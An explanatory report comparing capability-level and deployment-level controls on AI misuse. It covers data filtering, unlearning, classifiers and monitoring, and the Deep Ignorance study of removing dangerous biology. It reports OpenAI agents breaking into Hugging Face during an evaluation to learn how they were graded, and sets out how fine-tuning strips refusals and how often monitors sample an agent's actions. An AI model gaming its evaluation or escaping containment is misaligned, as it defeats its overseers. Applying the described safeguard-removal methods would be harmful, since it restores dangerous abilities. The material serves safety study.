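# Limiting what an AI model can do versus limiting how it is deployed

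## What capability-level and deployment-level controls are

Developers of advanced AI models can guard against misuse with capability-level controls, which keep a dangerous ability out of the model, or with deployment-level controls, which leave the ability in but restrict who uses the model, for what and with which tools. For example, one developer might remove texts about dangerous viruses from its training material, so that the finished model cannot answer a specialist's question about how bird flu becomes airborne in mammals. Another might train on everything, producing a model that could answer the question well, and then add a filter that blocks it. Members of the public would not get an answer from either model. But if someone got past the filter or obtained the model itself, the second model could answer the question and the first still could not.

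The first developer has used a *capability-level control*, a measure that keeps an ability out of the model. The second has used a *deployment-level control*, which leaves the ability in the model and restricts its use through filters, monitoring, permissions or limits on access. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the first kind in *Deep Ignorance*, training language models from scratch on text after removing *dual-use* biology, meaning biology that serves both protection and harm. As an example of the second kind, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger deployment controls and real-time monitoring on new models in 2025. The companies' own tests could not rule out that those models would help someone make a biological weapon.

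### Weights, training and hosted access

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and the model gains most of its general knowledge. *Fine-tuning* then trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, for example to make it better at reading medical images or to change its manner with users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and change the model for a small fraction of that.

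Most people use AI models through *hosted access*. The developer keeps the model's weights on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, which lets other people's software send requests too. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. An *open-weight model*, by contrast, is one whose weights anyone can download.

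A model is distinct from the system that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A developer can add safeguards to either, but those added to the system don't apply when the model is used without it.

### What each kind of control changes

What a person can do with AI depends on the model's own ability, the tools and information added to it, and the restrictions in force. A capability-level control changes only the model's ability, so it can fail even if nobody changes the weights, when the user can get the missing knowledge from another source. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use biology they had never learned when it was included in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

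Deployment-level controls change the restrictions on a model and the tools it has, but only the tools that the developer provides. What people add to a model is usually called *scaffolding*, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, information and a sequence of steps. Scaffolding turns a model that answers questions into an *agent* that carries out tasks. A developer can limit the scaffolding it runs itself, but when a customer writes their own, the developer controls little beyond the requests that reach its servers.

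A developer can also combine the two kinds of control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a company could host a model with no dual-use biology in its weights and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Option control*, though he is concerned with a different danger, an AI system seizing power by itself. He argues that an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment, so a developer can limit those options by changing either. Carlsmith has since replaced the essay with a newer series, but the distinction still helps explain why a weak model with good tools and a strong model with none may pose comparable problems.

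### Measures along the life of a model

The first method is *data filtering*, in which the developer removes chosen material before training so that the model never learns it. Sorting the material is hard because training sets are enormous and multilingual, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who reads it. *Position*, a paper on the control of AI capabilities (Siddiqui, Triantafillou et al., 2026), adds that filtering requires finding nearly every document that contributes to the unwanted ability. If the ability survives, the developer has to correct the data and pay to train the model again.

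Some abilities do not come from a distinct set of training documents. A model that can write good software, which customers pay for, also has much of what it needs to attack software. When a dangerous ability depends on general skills in this way, the two are said to be *entangled*. Entanglement limits every attempt to remove only the dangerous ability.

After pre-training, the developer can still change the model's weights. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Its *tamper resistance* is how much computing, data and skill someone would need to restore the lost ability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) start from the premise that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, while models trained on filtered data resist it longer.

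Deployment-level controls begin at the next stage, when the developer builds the system around the model. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The main threat to it is the *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards; a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Permissions set which files, accounts and websites an agent may access. They can be more reliable than classifiers, which make mistakes because they rely on statistical judgement. Siddiqui and colleagues describe systems that label each piece of incoming information by how far to trust it, then restrict what an agent can do, for instance by denying it the use of a bank account whenever untrusted text has influenced its decision. Such a rule holds however the model behaves, but only if the labels are right,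 which can't be taken for granted in practice.

At release, the developer sets *access tiers*, which are levels of access for defined groups of users, such as vetted security teams. The developer then monitors use for as long as the service runs. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 period, describes the usual sequence, in which the developer flags a user who repeatedly triggers the filter and may then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. The developer can also use the monitoring records to find new jailbreaks, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat.

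Monitoring helps only if it covers enough of a model's actions and prompts a response in time. In an example from Carlsmith, an AI agent needs five bad actions to copy itself out of the developer's computers, and overseers check one action in a thousand. Even if every check is perfect, the chance that they miss all five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5 per cent. A *control protocol* is a fixed procedure that combines monitoring, restricted permissions and human review so that a model cannot do serious damage even if it tries to.

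Protecting a model's weights from theft is neither a capability-level nor a deployment-level control, but deployment-level controls depend on it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework separates security measures, meant to prevent exfiltration of the weights, from deployment measures, meant to govern their use.

### Wider meanings of "capability control"

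Some authors use "capability control" for nearly everything in the list above, which can mislead readers who move between papers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for any way of avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do, rather than by shaping its goals. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* list his main methods: boxing (cutting contact with the outside world), incentives, stunting (limiting the AI's faculties or information) and tripwires that shut the system down when it crosses a set threshold. Only stunting can be a capability-level control in the narrow sense, and only when it limits the model itself, while boxing is much closer to permissions.

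Siddiqui and colleagues also deliberately use the term broadly. In a February 2026 paper, they argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. A request that is fine in a classroom may be criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as lessons. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context. They sort the methods of enforcing these limits into three layers.

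- *Data-based control* shapes what the model trains on, by filtering a large collection, by assembling a small one with care, or by generating synthetic text.
- *Learning-based control* changes the weights or the model's internal activity. It includes refusal training, learning from human ratings, unlearning and training against simulated attacks.
- *System-based control* works on the running product through standing instructions to the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and rules about the flow of information.

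The data layer is capability-level control and the system layer is deployment-level control. The learning layer includes both kinds. Unlearning aims to remove an ability. Steering pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can omit it. The authors' distinction between *removal* and *suppression* sorts these cases better than the layers do. They say that most learning-based methods only suppress an ability, and that even unlearning may leave traces from which it can return.

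They also respond to the objection that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove cleanly. They argue that making the knowledge harder to recover is useful in itself, since most attackers have limited means. That seems right, but it means the value of a removal depends on who is trying to reverse it.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is hard to classify as either kind of control. The developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it refuses such requests without an outside filter. This builds the refusal behavior into the weights, so it is present in every copy of them, but the harmful knowledge remains there too. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, say fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning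 can remove it.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Refusal training acts on propensities, while data filtering seems to work better on capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, and fails on general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in the data.

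Sources therefore classify refusal training differently. Siddiqui and colleagues put it in their learning layer. Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, groups safety fine-tuning with filters at the lowest level of its deployment controls. DeepMind's grouping is the better guide to what a determined person could do with a stolen or published model, because refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place. But the grouping obscures a practical difference, since a filter stays on the developer's server, while a casual downloader who runs the model unchanged will still encounter its refusals.

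A refusal also doesn't show which control produced it. A model that says "I can't help with that" may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and decline to give it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for the difference inside six models, three standard ones and a specially tuned version of each. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, typically because the person or thing was invented, and another asked for something it should decline on safety grounds. The other two were answerable versions of the same questions.

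For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activity on the answerable version from its activity on the refused one, and averaged the results to get a direction. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At the layer where the directions were most alike, the similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. The grounds for refusing became distinct mainly in later layers. So, at least in models this small, the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal processing as well as their wording, and an evaluator who wants to know whether a model lacks knowledge has to test for that knowledge. However, questions about invented people are a poor stand-in for questions about virology that was filtered out of the training data, because a model that never learned virology may not refuse at all and may give a confident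 wrong answer.

### Three tests

Any control can look sound while the developer runs the model and everyone uses it as intended. It faces a harder test when someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or outsiders build their own software around the model. The table shows what the outsider has in each case. The last row assumes that the builder uses hosted access.

| Outsider | What they hold | What the developer can still see or change |
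|---|---|---|
| Thief | A copy of weights that the developer meant to keep private, without the filters and monitors on its servers | Sees nothing of how the copy runs; cannot recall or correct it |
| Downloader | Weights that the developer published, with any code, documents and licence terms it chose to add | Sees nothing of private use; can issue a corrected version, which holders may ignore, and ask hosting sites to remove copies |
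| Outside software builder | An account and a channel for requests, plus their own tools, data and instructions; no weights | Sees requests and answers; can filter them, change the model, or limit or close the account; does not see what the builder's software does between requests |

Someone who steals a model's weights ends up with much the same thing as someone who downloads published ones. But a developer that plans to publish knows that only the protections in the weights will remain, and can filter training data and test the model with that in mind. The developer of a stolen model may have relied on its servers for most of the protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them more attractive targets.

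With the software builder, the developer keeps nearly all its controls but can no longer see what the model is being used for. The same review gives the example of a user who wants to start a car without its key and asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Neither question looks alarming alone, and a program can keep splitting up tasks this way for much longer than a person can. Hosted access also allows *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A customer can use it to copy part of what the model can do without having the weights.

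The situations can also combine. Someone who builds tools around a downloaded model controls both the weights and the scaffolding, and the developer can't see the requests or the results. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API has less control. They can change the model's behaviour, but the developer still runs the training, can inspect the training data, and can withdraw the fine-tuned model.

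## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

Engineers specify where a self-driving car will drive, including the road layout, speed limits and weather, before they judge whether it is safe. McDermid and colleagues contrast this with research on the most advanced AI models, where developers usually examine the model apart from any application, for example by checking whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Developers have good reason to try to build a safer model if a model can be dangerous in itself, but changing the model may accomplish little if the danger comes from what people do with it.

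### The argument from missing context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, no one can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where it will be used. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

They start from the premise that how much harm an output does depends on its context. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment,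 which is the only malicious part.

The next premise is that the model often lacks the context, because the attacker decides what to include in the request. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for the text without mentioning the malicious file that will go with it. Better judgement would not help the model, since the request doesn't contain the information it needs, and the phisher doesn't have to get past any safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which they consider potentially fixable.

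They conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including the marketing emails that many businesses want. Any less drastic rule would block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. They therefore want the main defences downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Engineers have been improving these for about two decades, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

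"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares trying to make a model that can't be misused to trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things. The comparison works well for phishing, which takes the same skill as many ordinary tasks. It works less well for specialised knowledge such as virology. A new computer contains none, but a language model may contain a great deal, and its developer can choose to leave some out.

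For that reason biology is the hardest of their examples to accept. They point out that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the difficult parts of an attack are getting the materials, growing cultures without infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so to guarantee that a model wouldn't help, a developer would have to make it refuse all questions about bioengineering. They may be right that a guarantee would require this, but a developer could still make an attack harder, though not impossible, by removing the specialised minority of answers. The company tests that Bengio and colleagues reported were inconclusive about the risk, which is a reason to try.

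Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Child sexual abuse imagery is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to make it, and they put the output of memorised copyrighted material in the same category. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent too, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check whether the person consented. In a correction they withdrew the example, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. They thereby concede that a blunt restriction on a model can be worth having even when the model lacks the context to apply it well.

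The argument also gives less support to deployment-level controls than one might expect. A safety classifier on the developer's server reads the same request and answer as the model, so it lacks the same context. Monitoring whole accounts is more promising, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together and sometimes use an actual attack as evidence of the user's intent. A developer can also check who the user is, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes, because an institutional affiliation is much harder to fake than a cover story in a prompt. Email scanners work outside the AI product, and the developer usually has no say over them, so they are neither capability-level nor deployment-level controls.

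### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the phishing example to a whole attack in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The attacker's software scans social media, picks out employees who have posted personal details, writes to each of them, and exploits the accounts of those who fall for the message. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept of exploiting the accounts, but their main point still holds. Much of the harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks, and that combination exists only in the attacker's scaffolding.

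They also consider giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information, so that it could judge intentions better. They reject this because it breaks the security principle of *least privilege*, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and because an attacker could then steal the information. They worry that making models useless for finding software flaws would deprive the defenders who repair those flaws of a tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

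*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues against government restrictions on which models companies may release. It compares them with the control of nuclear weapons, which works to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay access by a few months at most. It recommends that governments instead invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as paying people who report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It accepts that a short delay could help if defenders used it to prepare.

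Narayanan and Kapoor's position shifted further in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. No malicious user was involved, so the argument about concealed context doesn't apply. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they accept that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking.

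The admission about development and testing matters most here, because they had previously written that the risks of AI are realised when someone deploys it. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* repeated that claim as guidance for companies. Counting an evaluation as a kind of deployment could rescue the claim, but the word would then cover almost anything done with a model. Their views on remedies have changed less. They think that extra spending on controls outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach, is likely to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They expect neither to help against malicious users, and still rely on downstream defences there.

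### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, answered the original essay within two months. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), he agrees with many of its points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. Choosing well takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful.

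This is a modest claim, and since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the disagreement is over how many there are. Two requests show why this matters.

In the first case, from *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), someone asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The request could come from an intruder or from a security team looking for weaknesses to repair, and both need the same answer. Removing the ability would hurt the security team as much as the intruder, and since hacking is entangled with general coding skill, it could also make the model worse at programming. It is therefore better to check who is asking, or what they are authorised to test. In this case Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the model, and O'Keefe has no reason to disagree.

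Suppose someone asks how to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. A few researchers have a legitimate reason to know this, but almost nobody else does, so most users would lose nothing if the model couldn't answer. The harm could be enormous if the wrong person found out, and a developer can judge most of the danger from the subject of the question, even if the asker gives no context.

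An attacker could still disguise the question by splitting it into harmless-looking parts, as in the phishing attack. This works well against a model trained to refuse, because the model has to recognise what the questions are for. A model that never learned the material doesn't need to recognise their purpose, because some part of the task requires specialised knowledge it lacks, however the attacker divides it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against refusal training than against data filtering, which their essay barely discusses.

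This defence of filtering is incomplete, because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the general biology that remains or, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, use it when someone includes it in the prompt. Siddiqui and colleagues list compositional generalisation, a model's ability to combine things it learned separately, among the open problems for capability control. Arguments about context can't settle how much protection filtering gives, so researchers have to test it experimentally.

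### Ability and configuration

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a different argument for looking beyond the model. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that general ability does not determine how a system is assembled or what it is set to do. He described very advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than the single agent pursuing long-term goals that many writers had pictured. Together, the services could do everything the agent could, and developing new AI services would be one of their tasks. A translation service, for example, needs to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but it can have that knowledge without having any goal beyond translating.

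Drexler worried mainly about AI systems that pursue their own goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor began with human misuse. For both dangers, his claim implies that whoever assembles a system can decide what each part is for, what information it gets, how long it runs and which other part checks its work. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, since Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that known control methods would have prevented it. On their account, the same agents would have done much less damage in a better-built environment.

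The drug-discovery system MegaSyn shows that the same ability can be put to very different uses. MegaSyn proposes new molecules, normally rewarding those likely to affect the body in useful ways and penalising those likely to be toxic. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting by swapping a 1 and a 0, without teaching the system any new chemistry. The researchers then ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and it generated more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

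MegaSyn supports Drexler's claim, since the same chemistry served both purposes. It also supports the main objection to relying on that claim for safety, which is that whoever holds the software, or a model's weights, chooses the configuration. A responsible laboratory would leave the setting alone, but another person with the same files could change it by editing two digits. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had a similar weakness, since anyone running a copy could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

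Drexler can accept this objection, because he claimed only that a powerful system need not be dangerous, not that nobody will make it dangerous. But the objection is serious for a developer choosing controls, who can rely on careful configuration only while running the whole system. If the model is stolen or openly released, whoever has it can change the configuration, so it protects people only from users who leave it in place.

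### When restricting capabilities is warranted

If restrictions on models are sometimes justified, developers and governments need a way to decide when. Anderljung and Hazell, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed one. They use "capabilities" to mean what a person can do, so their "capability restrictions" include both what this report calls capability-level controls (changes to the model) and deployment-level controls (such as filters and limits on access), along with limits on things like computer chips and chemical ingredients.

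In "Protecting Society from AI Misuse", Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the *Misuse Chain*. A person acquires the capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and others then respond. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they generally prefer to intervene late, because by then people know more about what happened. Police mostly investigate crimes after the fact for the same reason. Restrictions at the start of the chain are blunter and stop more good uses, a problem they call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They note, for example, that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while someone who wanted a violent image could ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

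To assess the trade-off they multiply two ratios. The *value ratio* compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses. The *targetedness ratio* compares how much a restriction reduces each. (In one sentence they define the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their formula and examples put the effect on misuse on top.) Written out in full:

trade-off = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

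Multiplying the numerators gives the harm prevented, and multiplying the denominators gives the benefit lost. A ratio above 1 means that the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it removes, before counting expense or loss of privacy.

Suppose there is one malicious question about network security for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and a malicious question does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. If a filter stops 90 per cent of the malicious questions and 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, and a stopped question loses its whole effect, the targetedness ratio is 18. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8, which means the filter blocks 1.8 times as much harm as good and is worth having. But if the filter can't tell the two groups apart, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing problem, the targetedness ratio falls to 1 and the filter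 blocks ten times as much good as harm.

Suppose the proportion of malicious requests is the same for questions about pathogens, but each one does 100,000 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good. Then even a filter that can't tell the two groups apart prevents 100 times as much harm as the good it blocks. A restriction is less targeted when context is missing, but it can still be right if the misuse is bad enough. The weakness of this method is that the answer depends almost entirely on figures for rare catastrophes, and nobody has good ones.

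Anderljung and Hazell also give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities, without requiring that all of them hold.

- *Later defences are weak.* Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because defending against one is so difficult.
- *The harm is large,* either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. An app built to remove people's clothes in photographs has few benefits to lose.
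- *The restriction barely affects good uses.* A record of which user produced which output, for instance, helps investigators while leaving most people's work alone.

Toxin design meets the first two conditions, and the authors suggest how to approach the third. A company could offer a drug-discovery model only through an API, block molecules above a set toxicity, and approve exceptions for researchers who develop antidotes. Phishing is a weaker case. The authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a model can hardly tell a phishing email from a marketing one, and add that determined attackers could fine-tune a model to write phishing emails anyway. They still see some value in hosted access, mainly because it can make later defences work better.

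The formula also shows that a filter is less useful once a developer publishes the model's weights. Attackers can delete it, so it prevents little or no misuse, but it may still hinder honest users who leave it on. Anderljung and Hazell add in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary of the paper, that a developer cannot undo an open release even if severe harm follows.

If an attacker could get the same help from another model or a search engine, a restriction prevents little harm however well it works. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger a model adds beyond such alternatives *marginal risk*. In 2024 they reported, from work with a larger group, that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk in sexual images made without consent. The finding on software flaws now looks out of date, given their later comments about underestimating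 progress in hacking.

### What each view predicts

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restrictions on models should burden honest users about as much as attackers, and an attacker who can't use one model should find a comparable one within months. Damage should depend mainly on how well hospitals, email providers and DNA suppliers have prepared. Hacking already provides some evidence for this. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an acceptance that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive tools from malicious users. A restriction that kept a hacking ability from attackers for several years would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

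If Drexler's claim is right, the same model should be safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another. The claim would be much less plausible if capable models regularly escaped from well-designed limits. Failures in which the operator left out known precautions, as at OpenAI, count against the operator rather than the claim.

O'Keefe's position and Anderljung and Hazell's conditions together imply that the best control should vary by subject. Knowledge of dangerous biology should be a good candidate for removal from a model, because few people need it and defences against an outbreak are weak. Knowledge of hacking should be a poor one. A model trained without the dangerous biology should do nearly everything else as well as a model trained with it, and should remain less useful to an attacker who steals or downloads it. If the removal damages general ability, or someone can easily reverse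 it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right even about dangerous biology, the subject least favourable to their argument.

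## A language model trained without dangerous biology

The most thorough public test of removing dangerous biology from a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. The researchers, from the open-model group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained the same model from scratch several times and changed only the training text, so differences between the finished models should come from filtering that text. They also attacked the models using methods available to anyone who has the weights.

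### How the filter worked

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public collection of exam questions and scientific papers, for examples of what their filter should remove. The collection covers *proxy knowledge*, biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their results. It includes 24,453 papers that experts had marked as relevant.

The researchers first built a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 of the marked papers and picked out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. On a second pass, it dropped terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also removed those that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Looking up words takes very little computing, so they could check more than 400 million documents. About 92 per cent contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the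 training data.

The second step used a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each flagged document between 0 and 1 for proxy knowledge. The researchers rejected anything above about 0.01, because they preferred deleting harmless text to missing relevant text.

Training had a long first stage on web pages and a short second stage on better text, much of it scientific. The "strong filter" used only the keyword list and deleted every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in the first stage and 9.36 per cent in the second. The "weak filter" did the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it deleted 4.96 per cent. Running both the keyword list and the classifier on all the text took the most computing, adding 0.83 per cent to the amount used for training. About two-thirds of that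 went on preparing examples for the classifier.

The filter took little computing power but was crude. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier also made odd mistakes, such as rejecting an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

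### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One training run took 128 specialised chips about five days. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the exam, WMDP-Bio, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25. Three other language models, shown only the answer options, all picked the right one for 405 of the questions. The researchers removed those questions, leaving 868. They also made a second version that doesn't show the model the options together. For this version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own and counted the most probable as its choice.

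| Model | Multiple choice, repaired | Answers scored separately | General exam (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answers were presented separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from skill at ruling out bad options, but it could also come from real knowledge that the filter missed or that the models learned from general biology.

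General ability barely changed, as O'Keefe's position predicts for a specialised subject. However, when the researchers chose exam subjects to check for side effects, they left out virology because it overlaps with the material they had filtered. Their results show that most users would lose little, but do not measure the loss to vaccine researchers, who have the best reason to object.

### Why changes made after training come undone

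The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which had been among the hardest post-training safeguards to remove in earlier tests. Circuit breaking trains small additions to a finished model. On harmless text, the additions leave the model's internal activity unchanged. On dangerous text, they push the activity in an unrelated direction, so that the model's output becomes incoherent. Before any attack, the two methods worked about equally well, though circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple choice and filtering was slightly better when the answers were evaluated separately.

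The attack consisted of fine-tuning the models on the marked papers, which were the source of the exam questions. It ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but according to O'Brien and colleagues' summary for EleutherAI, they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

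A second attack used only Wikipedia articles for fine-tuning, with no papers on dangerous biology. Circuit breaking failed again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model to answer specialist questions about viruses, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning had disrupted the changes that kept the model from using it.

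Other methods applied after training have the same weakness. An attacker can reverse refusal training with examples of compliance, which need not contain any dangerous information. Most unlearning methods scramble a model's internal activity on a topic or make the right answers less likely, but much of the underlying knowledge survives. The attacker only has to recover what the model already learned, which takes a few hundred training steps at most. Honest users can undo these protections by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. With a filtered model, the attacker has to teach the missing subject, which requires text that contains it.

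Earlier researchers had rarely needed long fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues list ten previous papers that used such attacks to draw dual-use biology out of models with more than a billion parameters. In four of them, the fine-tuning lasted 20 steps or fewer, and the longest attack lasted 3,000.

### Fifty dollars

The attack that filtering resisted was small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) work out its cost in a footnote to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a paper mainly about protein models. O'Brien and colleagues used two H200 data-centre chips for about 17 hours, or 34 chip-hours in total, to make four fine-tuning runs. A single run that adjusts every weight would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50, at $5 per chip-hour.

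This is the cost of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which left the filtered models somewhat behind the unfiltered one. A complete reversal would presumably cost more, but probably not much more. They note that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

A safeguard can be more than ten times as hard to remove as other safeguards and still be cheap to remove, because removing the others costs almost nothing. At the same rate, 300 steps would cost about $1.50, and roughly 30 times that is about $45.

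The attack costs little because the developer's original training already supplied nearly everything the attacker needs. A published model can already handle scientific English and general biology, so the attacker only has to teach it the material that was filtered out, rather than train a model from scratch. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the number used in the original training.

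The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting it could be the real obstacle. The WMDP exams and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on expert help. That is plausible for secret or scattered information but less convincing for the proxy material, since the marked papers came from PubMed, a public database, and the expense was in choosing them. A good filter also does some of the choosing, because it rejects the documents an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution.

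Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that filtering's advantage could vanish or even reverse, depending on how the attack was set up. The figure of 10,000 steps therefore describes the models' resistance to particular attacks, and other attacks may need fewer steps.

Filtering probably does stop a person who downloads a model, has no special data and has never fine-tuned anything. It would slow down a small group with some technical skill. It would hardly hinder a well-funded laboratory, a government or anyone who steals the weights.

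### Answers supplied in the prompt

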